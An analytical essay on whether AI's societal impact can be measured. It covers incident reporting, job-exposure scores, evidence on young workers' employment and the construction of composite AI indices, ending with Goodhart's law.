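The EU's rules are broader. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that most of them follow sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

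The AI Act also requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. They will generally have 15 days, or ten after a death. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so bias in a hiring tool could count. But the high-risk rules have been postponed until at least December 2027, so few of these reports are likely before then. When the duty starts, recorded incidents in Europe will jump whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

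Neither law makes companies publish how much people use their systems, so neither will yield a rate.

### Building a rate

Among uses of AI, robotaxis come closest to having a single indicator of harm. American regulators require reports of crashes, and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel. Researchers can therefore compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road. The AI Incident Database has entries for Waymo cars that blocked an ambulance, drove onto light-rail tracks and entered a flooded road, but these entries don't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

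Other uses of AI need their own denominators, such as conversations about health for a chatbot, applications screened for a hiring tool, or patients treated for a medical device. A single denominator for all of AI would count uses of a photo filter together with uses of a surgical robot. Companies already have these usage numbers. A law could require them to publish usage by broad category every year and to report a short list of serious harms for each category in a common format. The OECD has proposed a reporting framework with 29 criteria, which could serve as the format.

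Somebody would also have to estimate how many harms the reports miss. Ecologists have a method for counting fish in a lake, which is to catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two incident databases the formula is:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Suppose that 180 of the 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 also appeared among about 3,900 in the OECD's monitor. The estimated total would be 362 × 3,900 / 180, or roughly 7,800, so the database would have included about one incident in 22. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. But both draw on the news, so a case missing from one is likely to be missing from the other, and the true total would be higher. Hospital records, insurance claims or court files would make a better second list.

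Fraud data offer a way to check whether existing incident counts carry any information about harm. Banks and police forces keep records of impersonation scams, and editors of the AI Incident Database do not rely on them. Researchers could test whether a rise in a country's fraud entries in the database predicts higher recorded losses the following year, after controlling for the number of news articles about AI. If news coverage alone predicts the losses equally well, the entries add nothing to it.

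## Does job exposure track what happens to workers?

Economists use exposure scores to find slow changes that incident counts miss, such as a fall in graduate hiring. These scores estimate how much of each job AI could do or speed up. Newspaper claims that AI threatens a large share of jobs usually rest on one of them. A score that predicted which workers would lose out would give governments time to help them.

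### Rating a job task by task

The usual measure of job exposure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. It starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would at least halve the time each task takes a worker without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built on it, and 0 otherwise. A job's exposure, which the study calls β, is the average of its task scores.

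In an invented example, a customer service representative has ten tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, such as answering written questions. To do the same for four more, such as issuing refunds, the model would need software that connects it to the company's records. AI would be little help with the last two, such as inspecting a returned product.

β = (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.6

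This job is 40% exposed if we count only the tasks the model can do alone, and 80% exposed if we also count the software-dependent tasks in full.

Even the middle figure doesn't mean AI can do 60% of the job. If all ten tasks take equally long and AI halves the time on 60% of the work, the representative saves 30% of the week. If inspecting returns and the other unexposed task fill half the week, the saving drops to about 19%, but β is still 0.6. The raters also based their scores on the language models of 2023, so the zero scores are the most likely to be out of date.

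### The same job on three scales

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based an earlier measure on human abilities instead of tasks. They asked people how relevant each of ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, is to abilities such as oral comprehension. An occupation scores highly if it depends heavily on the abilities to which AI is most relevant. In their 2023 version for language models, legal services was the most exposed industry, which makes sense because much of a lawyer's work is reading, writing and reasoning. But lawyers rank fairly low on the task ratings for a job that people can do from home. Their tasks include negotiating and appearing in court, and a model that reads well doesn't halve the time those take.

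AI companies can also measure exposure by looking at how people use their products. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) calls this "observed exposure". It starts from the tasks that a language model could speed up in theory and gives a job a higher score if people use Claude for those tasks at work, especially if they hand over the whole task. This is closer to adoption than to capability, but it reflects only one company's customers. In Anthropic's first release of usage data, in early 2025, 37% of conversations were about computing and mathematical work, which employs about 3% of American workers. Bookkeeping clerks score highly on the task ratings, but a usage measure would put them near zero if their employers had bought a rival product or no AI product at all.

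### Equal exposure, opposite results

No exposure score, however well built, contains enough information to predict employment, because customers respond when AI makes something cheaper. Suppose that AI saves a share s of the time needed to produce something, that labour is the only cost, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, then:

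new employment / old employment = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

Two jobs both have an exposure of 0.6, and AI saves 30% of the time in each. People need only so many tax returns, so demand for them responds weakly to price (elasticity ε = 0.5). Companies can always think of more software to build, so demand for it responds strongly (ε = 1.5). These elasticities are invented but plausible.

| | Tax returns | Software |
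|---|---|---|
| Change in output sold | +20% | +71% |
| Change in employment if everyone uses AI | −16% | +20% |
| If AI reaches only a quarter of the work | −4% | +4% |
| If checking AI's work takes back a third of the time saved | −11% | +12% |

The last two rows show the effects of slow adoption and new tasks, both of which are real. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years.

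The formula also gives every worker in an occupation the same exposure score, whether they are 23 or 50. But if AI takes over the routine work that firms used to give beginners, a firm may hire fewer of them and still want more experienced staff to direct and check the AI.

### Young workers on American payrolls

Age matters more than anything else in the best-known test of exposure scores, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by β and compared employment in each with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

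The study found no sign of mass job losses. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

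Firms hired fewer of these young people but did not dismiss them any faster than before, and base pay hardly changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the comparison every month.

How people use AI also seems to matter more than how much they could use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps them do it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where people used Claude most to do tasks for them. It did not fall consistently where people mostly used Claude for help, and that use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. An exposure score that ignores this distinction groups both kinds of occupation together.

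### Interest rates, the pandemic and degrees

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms they could follow since 2018. They also allowed for other explanations one at a time.

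| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. This test may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices, because its measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

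The pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by the time ChatGPT appeared.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposure scores may happen to pick out graduate jobs. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education also removes some of AI's effect. There is also some evidence for an effect of AI in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, because the most exposed of them lost young workers too, while the least exposed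 grew.

The choice of exposure measure matters less here than the disagreement over lawyers suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including Felten's and one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13%.

The size of the employment gap depends heavily on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. A summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey's weights.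 ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average firm. If small new businesses are hiring the graduates whom big companies turn away, the ADP sample would miss that hiring.

### Why Yale sees so little

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, asks whether the mix of occupations across the whole workforce is changing unusually fast. It uses a dissimilarity index, which adds up the sizes of the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total. If office jobs fall from 60% to 55% of employment and all other jobs rise from 40% to 45%, the index is 5%, so one worker in twenty would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

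Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, co-written by one of the researchers, reports broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that, as of June 2026, the Yale lab still saw no connection between AI use and employment. The mix of jobs was changing a little faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived, but along similar lines.

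A rough calculation shows how the Yale and Stanford findings can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups when ChatGPT came out. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1.1% of all workers. Experienced workers in the same occupations have gained jobs, which helps keep up those occupations' shares of employment. A measure of the whole workforce would therefore barely change, even though the shortfall was serious for the young workers.

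### Denmark follows firms that use AI

Researchers in Denmark don't have to rely on exposure scores, because they can link surveys of AI use to administrative records of everyone's job and pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and followed them in the records until December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and made the same comparison between workplaces. They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised the work, adding tasks such as overseeing AI.

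Economists at Denmark's central bank have since found a result closer to Stanford's. In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) studied about 4,000 firms with some 800,000 workers, using monthly data from 2018 to 2025. They compared firms that adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend, and wages were flat. The shortfall was mostly among people under 30 and came from reduced hiring.

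Employment grew at adopters and non-adopters alike. The 8% figure assumes that each firm's growth before 2023 would have continued in a straight line, but a firm that expanded quickly after the pandemic might have slowed down anyway. Bonin and colleagues also found no effect on total Danish employment, apparently because other employers hired the people adopters did not.

The two Danish results differ partly because Bonin and colleagues had another year of data and counted any use of AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots. Surveys of employed people are also a poor way to find people who were not hired.

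Bonin and colleagues found that the decline occurred in jobs their measure classes as highly exposed to augmentation, meaning AI that helps workers, but the Stanford researchers found it in jobs where AI does the task itself. Either the two countries differ or researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether AI is helping workers or replacing them.

AI adoption does not always go with fewer jobs, either. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched data on more than 12,000 European and American firms and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker in the EU by 4% without reducing employment.

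### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Journalists often ask employers why they are cutting jobs instead of using exposure. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted the announced American job cuts that employers attribute to AI. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the firm's latest figures. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number, and for 142,393 from January through November. The 11-month total is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

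The series varies too much from month to month to track a gradual change in the economy. AI accounted for 40% of announced cuts in May, about 3% in October and 28% in November. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that companies had cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, which leaves only about 8,700 for August through October. A few large announcements can determine a month's total. Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would use automation to cut its supply workforce by 20 to 30%, though the plan runs until 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts that month's cuts in consumer products at 16,807, the most since at least 2012.

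Employers have reasons to blame AI for more layoffs than it causes. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, management professor Peter Cappelli says that blaming AI is "the kind of thing investors want to hear". A company may also cut staff in one product area to pay for AI projects in another, and truthfully cite AI even though no AI system does the work of the people who left. Total announced cuts are down 41% this year, so some of the rise in layoffs attributed to AI may come from companies blaming AI for cuts they would once have put down to costs.

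Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. AI has become unpopular, and blaming it for layoffs risks trouble with unions, customers and politicians. Many employers can give a vaguer reason instead. In November 2025, employers attributed 20,217 job cuts to "restructuring" and 6,280 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), but nobody outside those companies knows how much of the restructuring involved AI.

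More importantly, the count leaves out hiring. Both the Stanford and the central bank studies found that firms adjust by hiring fewer young people, and companies don't announce jobs they decide not to advertise. The count could therefore stay low for years while entry-level work disappeared. It could also rise sharply in a month when little had changed. It would be more informative if Challenger or a statistical agency asked the same employers a year later how many of the cut jobs they had refilled.

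### Records that would settle the question

The one thing exposure scores have predicted fairly well so far is where young Americans would find fewer openings. To find out whether AI is the reason, researchers would need to know which firms use AI, for which tasks and since when. Like Goodger and Wierzbicka, the Yale researchers want usage data from AI companies. They ask for it from all the leading providers, including data on business use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The providers could publish monthly totals by occupation and industry, split into tasks that AI does outright and tasks where it assists, without revealing anyone's conversations.

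With those figures, economists could use fixed 2023 exposure scores to forecast next year's hiring for each occupation and age group, then compare the results with forecasts based on each occupation's share of graduates and its growth before 2022. If the exposure forecasts were no more accurate, exposure would be little more than a stand-in for education. If actual usage predicted hiring better than exposure did, governments should collect usage data and stop quoting exposure scores.

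Employers have the records needed to test whether AI causes changes in hiring. Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't is unreliable, because adopters are larger, more productive and often already changing in different ways. But large companies usually introduce a new tool in some offices before others, which allows a fairer comparison. If a bank gave an AI system to a random half of its branches six months before the rest, it could check whether the first group hired fewer beginners, and whether the drop was concentrated in jobs with high exposure scores. If hiring fell equally in both groups, the bank would have to look for another cause.

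## Can unlike effects be added into one score?

Even if researchers knew exactly how many entry-level jobs AI had removed, a single indicator would still have to combine that figure with others, such as the number of cancers AI had helped doctors find early and the money people had lost to deepfake scams. Anyone can put these figures on a common scale and average them, but it is harder to say whether the average measures anything.

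### Is there one quantity to measure?

A doctor who suspects an infection may check a patient's temperature, pulse and white blood cell count. An infection tends to raise all three, so skipping one makes the diagnosis less certain but doesn't change what the doctor is looking for. Income, education and occupation, by contrast, make up a person's socioeconomic status, so a sociologist who leaves out education is measuring something else. Statisticians call the first kind of measure reflective and the second formative.

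da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, write the two as equations:

- reflective: xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ
- formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Here η is the construct, each x is an indicator, and ε and ζ are errors. In a reflective measure, λ is how strongly the construct affects each indicator, and researchers can estimate it from the correlations between indicators. In a formative measure, γ is how much each indicator contributes to the construct. Researchers cannot estimate γ from those correlations, so somebody has to choose it.

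Capability scores are close to reflective (driven by one hidden quantity), since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If AI's impact were treated as reflective too, the hidden quantity would be adoption, because the spread of AI through an economy changes output, hiring and fraud all at once. But two countries where people use AI equally could fare very differently if one retrained its workers and prosecuted scammers and the other did neither.

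The formative model fits better, because leaving jobs out of an index of AI's impact would change what the index measures. The value of "AI's impact on society" depends on which effects the index's makers include and how much weight they give each one, so it is not a quantity that researchers could discover with better instruments.

### Where exchange rates come from

GDP also depends on a definition, and few people think it meaningless. Statisticians can add haircuts and cars together because market prices already give their relative values.

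Climate scientists use physics to convert greenhouse gases into a common unit. They compare how much heat a tonne of each gas traps with how much a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane traps roughly 28 times as much, so ten tonnes of carbon dioxide and one of methane count as about 38 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Even adding greenhouse gases into one total requires people to choose a time period. Methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, so a tonne of it counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but about 28 over 100 years. If a country emits one tonne less methane and 50 tonnes more carbon dioxide, its total rises by 22 tonnes at the 100-year rate and falls by 30 tonnes at the 20-year rate. Scientists can calculate either rate precisely, but they can't say whether the next 20 years matter more than the next 100.

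AI's effects have no common unit. Some can be measured in money, and governments put a money value on lives saved when they decide which roads to make safer. But many have no price, so the makers of an index that includes them have to invent a rate for converting them into the score.

### Building the score

The 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission sets out ten steps for building a composite index. The choices that matter most here are which indicators to include and how to put them on one scale, weight them and combine them. A further step tests how much the result depends on those choices.

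The handbook advises index makers to start from a definition and choose indicators based on what the index should measure, even when other data are easier to get. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. If an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products, a country can raise its score by spending more to invent the same things. An AI index that added data centre investment to productivity gains would have the same problem.

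The choice of normalisation method can change the results. Ranking countries on each indicator is simple but discards the distances between them. Standardisation gives every indicator an average of zero and the same spread, so extreme values count for more. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 100. Suppose the leading country invests $60 billion in AI, another invests $6 billion and the lowest invests nothing. The middle country scores 10. The next year it doubles its investment to $12 billion, but its score falls to 6.7 because the leader has tripled its own investment to $180 billion. The HDI avoids this because UNDP fixes the ends of each scale in advance.

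According to the handbook, weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to set them. Equal weights are a judgement too, and their effect depends on how the makers group the indicators. In an index with six economic indicators and two on safety, a plain average of all eight gives the economy 75% of the weight. Averaging within each group first, then across the two groups, gives it 50%, and each safety indicator then counts three times as much as each economic one.

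Makers can instead derive the weights from the data with principal component analysis, a common statistical method that gives the most weight to indicators that vary a lot and move together. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues put it, this answers "what varies most?" and not "what matters most?" Some makers ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, which the OECD handbook recommends for at most ten to twelve indicators.

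An indicator's real influence can also differ from its stated weight. Beauducel and Kock (2026) explain in *Purely analytic composites* that indicators that correlate with one another have more influence on the total. Suppose an index gives equal weight to standardised measures of AI investment, AI adoption and safety. Across countries, investment and adoption have a correlation of 0.8, and safety is uncorrelated with both. Because investment and adoption overlap so much, the index in effect counts the same thing twice. It has a correlation of 0.84 with each of them, but only 0.47 with safety.

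Beauducel and Kock's correction adjusts the weights for these correlations. In the example, it would raise safety's weight from 33% to 47%, and the index would then correlate equally with all three. But correlations change from year to year, so the weights would have to change too, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### Two years, two winners

In the following invented example, an agency scores AI's impact on economic gains, jobs and safety, each from 0 to 100. Higher is better, so a low score for jobs means that many workers have lost out.

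| | Gains | Jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Year B | 60 | 60 | 54 |

Which year was better depends on the formula.

| Method | Year A | Year B | Better year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 58 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, jobs counted twice | 55 | 58.5 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, scale for gains halved | 46.7 | 48 | B |
| Geometric mean | 57.7 | 57.9 | B |
| Geometric mean, scale for gains halved | 45.8 | 46.0 | B |

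When two years are compared by arithmetic mean, only the differences between their scores matter. Year A is 20 points ahead of year B on gains, 20 behind on jobs and 6 ahead on safety, so its total is 6 points higher and its mean 2 points higher. If jobs count twice, the difference in totals becomes 20 − 40 + 6 = −14, and B ranks higher.

The agency could easily end up halving the scale for gains. Suppose it gives 100 points for gains of $100 billion, so year A's $80 billion scores 80 and year B's $60 billion scores 60. If it then decides that $200 billion is a more realistic maximum, the scores fall to 40 and 30. A's lead on gains shrinks from 20 points to 10, and B now has the higher overall score, although neither the economy nor the weights have changed. Under an arithmetic mean, halving a scale has the same effect on the ranking as halving its weight.

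The geometric mean depends on ratios instead. A has 4/3 of B's gains score, 2/3 of its jobs score and 10/9 of its safety score. These multiply to 80/81, so B is very slightly ahead. Halving the scale for gains halves both years' gains scores, so their ratio stays 4/3 and the order doesn't change.

This protection applies only to changes at the top of the scale. If the agency kept the maximum at $100 billion but set the zero point at $20 billion, the two years would score 75 and 50 on gains. The ratio between those scores would rise to 3/2, and A would have the higher geometric mean, 56.5 to 54.5.

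The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family of formulas, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe as a dial:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the three scores. The value of p therefore determines how far a good result can make up for a bad one. In year A, one extra point of gains makes up for one lost point of jobs under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean it takes two, because the jobs score is half the gains score. For these two years, the higher-scoring year switches from A to B at a p of about 0.1. Observing the economy could not show whether the right p is above or below that value.

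Defenders of composites can reply, with some evidence, that the example is set up to be close. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues tried 17 methods on ten imaginary countries, most of the methods produced similar rankings. The exceptions were methods that derive weights from the data, and countries that did well on some things and badly on others. But most forecasts of AI's effects describe that kind of uneven profile, with large economic gains alongside losses for some workers.

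### When the years can only be ranked

Scoring two years 40 and 60 implies that the agency knows how far apart they are. Often it would know only which year was better for safety or for jobs. It could then rank one year above another if it was better on at least two of the three dimensions.

Choosing the year that scores higher on more measures can fail when there are three years to compare. Suppose year C scores 50 on gains, 50 on jobs and 70 on safety. A scores higher than B on gains and safety, B scores higher than C on gains and jobs, and C scores higher than A on jobs and safety. Each year loses to another on two of the three measures, so no year is best.

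The same thing happens with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and answer length across 57 subjects and found cycles like this in 51 of them. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. With at least three years to compare and at least two dimensions, no rule based on rankings alone can do all of the following:

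- produce a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on each dimension
- put one year above another whenever every dimension does
- decide between two years without regard to how any other year ranks
- avoid letting a single dimension decide everything

Average ranks, a popular alternative to voting, violate the third condition. If the agency compares only A and B, A has the better average rank because it comes first on two of the three dimensions. If the agency adds C, each year has one first place, one second and one third, so all three tie even though nothing about A or B has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

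One of two ways around this problem relies on the data having a convenient pattern. Suppose the years could be arranged in a line from little AI use to heavy use, with gains rising all the way, jobs falling all the way and safety best somewhere in the middle. Each dimension would then have one best point on the line, and years would rank lower on that dimension the further they were from that point in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues show that voting gives a consistent ranking in such cases. The pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested, or 41%. It can't hold for A, B and C, because the year in the middle of the line should never come last on any dimension, and each of these years comes last on some dimension.

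The other way around Arrow's theorem is to use scores instead of rankings. According to *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021), Ralph Keeney proved in 1976 that averaging ratings meets all of Arrow's conditions. So a single score for AI is still possible, but rankings don't contain enough information to produce one. The indicator's makers have to say how large each difference is and how much it matters. That requires exchange rates again, which brings back the problem of the halved scale.

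### Winners and losers inside the average

Each dimension's score is itself an average over people. Suppose 100 workers earn the same, and AI raises the pay of 90 of them by 10% and halves the pay of the other ten. Average pay rises by 4%, despite the severe loss to one worker in ten.

No formula for combining gains, jobs and safety can correct this, because the formula receives only one number for each. The geometric mean penalises a society whose jobs score is much lower than its gains score, but it does not reflect who has the jobs. The agency has to make the correction earlier, when it measures pay. If it used the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low earners, the same change would count as a fall of almost 2%. It could also publish a separate figure for the people most at risk, such as workers under 25 in exposed occupations.

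An average also doesn't show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly. If ten people lose their jobs to AI, ten lose their savings to a deepfake scam and ten are wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm, the three scores are the same whether this happens to 30 different people or to the same ten. Poverty researchers avoid this problem by starting from individuals. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain, the Multidimensional Poverty Index adds up each person's deprivations and counts the person as poor if the total reaches a cut-off. It then multiplies the share of poor people by their average level of deprivation. An AI version would need a survey that asked the same people about their work, money and treatment by public services. It would still need weights and a cut-off, but "4% of adults were seriously harmed by AI in more than one way" is much easier to understand than a score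 of 57.7.

### What existing AI indices add up

Organisations already publish composite indices of AI for whole countries, though none of the three best documented ones measures its effects on people.

The OECD launched the OECD.AI Index in 2026. Its five components follow the OECD's recommendations to governments on research, access to AI, regulation, skills and international co-operation. The index is "not intended as a country ranking", and the OECD advises caution when comparing years because the indicators may change. The index can help a ministry find gaps in its AI policy, but it doesn't measure whether the policy has helped anyone.

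Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries using 42 indicators in eight groups. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact, but the indicators mostly cover activity. The responsible AI indicators, for example, count papers submitted to six conferences. The team considered including the share of businesses that use AI but found that surveys covered too few countries.

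The tool's default weights are the median of those chosen by four senior team members. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly. This is a sensible way to avoid misleading rankings, but a low weight can then mean either that a topic is unimportant or that it is badly measured, and users can't tell which from the score.

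The Global Index on Responsible AI, which doesn't measure real-world impacts, covers 135 countries. Government policy makes up 60% of its score, conditions such as the rule of law 30% and civil society 10%. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also describes a penalty for governments that use AI systems posing unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. The penalty reduces the score by 4% for one documented case, 7% for two, 9% for three and 10% for four or more. It is meant to stop good policies from fully offsetting such abuses, but a country with a score of 80 and one case would still get 76.8, ahead of a country with a score of 75 and no cases.

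The positions of the United States and China depend heavily on what an index sets out to measure. The table adds a fourth index, *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) from the telecoms news site Fierce Network, which ranks countries by how well they turn AI into economic capability and keep control of the infrastructure behind it.

| Source | What the index combines | United States | China |
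|---|---|---|---|
| Fattorini and colleagues, 2023 data | AI activity | 1st | 2nd |
| Fierce Network, 2026 | Economic capability and control | 10th | 1st |
| Adeleke and colleagues, 2026 | Responsible AI governance | 27th | 42nd |

These rankings don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. A newspaper that reported any one of them as the overall ranking of countries on AI would mislead its readers.

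### How stable are the rankings?

In an unusually thorough robustness test, an independent audit rebuilt the Global Index on Responsible AI's ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two versions came from combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of average. The other five used only ranks or pairwise comparisons.

The top and bottom of the table hardly moved, and Norway stayed first throughout the published range, but the middle was much less stable. Even among the versions closest to the official method, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. China officially ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th.

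The published ranges also leave out the choices that mattered most, because they cover only the 15 versions that use an arithmetic average and simple scaling, minus each country's best and worst result. Geometric averages changed the ranking more than any other choice, mainly because many countries scored zero on some indicators, and one zero can reduce a geometric mean to zero. To limit this effect, the auditors added 50 points to every score before averaging and subtracted 50 afterwards. If the agency in the invented example did the same, year A would score 58.8 and year B 58.0, reversing the order given by the ordinary geometric average.

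Adeleke and colleagues leave these versions out because they depart from the index's own design. That is reasonable if readers accept the design. But a reader who thinks good policy shouldn't make up for weak civil society disputes that design, and for that reader the ranges are too narrow. Robustness tests also can't show that the index includes the right things, because a ranking of countries by the number of AI conferences they host could be perfectly stable without measuring AI's impact on society.

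### Arguing about weights

The best defence of composite indices is that their weights are value judgements and that this is an advantage. According to the OECD handbook, an index can be valid without objective weights as long as the whole process is transparent. Stanford's tool goes further by letting users set the weights themselves with sliders from 0 to 10.

Open weights can make a vague quarrel precise. In the invented example, let g, j and s be the weights on gains, jobs and safety. Under an arithmetic mean, year A beats year B if

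g + 0.3s > j

An investor who prefers A and a trade unionist who prefers B could argue about whether AI had been good for the country. With the formula, they would see that they disagree only about whether jobs deserve more weight than gains plus three-tenths of the weight on safety. If one year scores higher than another on every component, no choice of weights can reverse the order, so they would agree on which year was better.

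The agency could also report how often each year scores higher. If every way of dividing the weight among the three dimensions is equally likely, A scores higher in about 62% of cases. Reporting that figure is more honest than announcing that A won by two points. But if the agency changes the maximum on the gains scale to $200 billion, the figure drops to 49%. Publishers who let readers debate their weights therefore need to let them debate the scales too, and Stanford's tool has no slider for scales.

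A more practical weakness of sliders is that they give each user a different score, which can't show whether things got better in a country last year. Journalists will therefore quote the default score, which in Stanford's case reflects the judgement of four people. Anyone can inspect their choices, unlike those behind IMD's AI Safety Clock, but few readers will.

Publishers could get better defaults by asking the public. In conjoint analysis, one of the methods in the handbook, people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. Researchers could describe pairs of years like A and B to a large random sample of people and ask which year they would rather live through. About ten choices from each of a few hundred people in a group would normally be enough to estimate that group's weights.

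The results would help settle whether a single score is justified. If executives, nurses and translators had similar weights, an index using them would come close to representing a shared judgement. If their weights differed so much that they disagreed about whether the country was doing better or worse, no single set of weights could represent them all. A separate score for each group would then be more accurate, and it would show the public which groups thought AI was making things better.

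## What happens when the indicator becomes a target?

Even if everyone accepted a score's weights, the score could lose its meaning once people stood to gain from raising it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said that any pattern found in statistics is likely to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had been using measures of the money supply to guide policy, and the measures they targeted were the ones whose links with the rest of the economy broke down most. His remark became Goodhart's law, which most people now quote in a later version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

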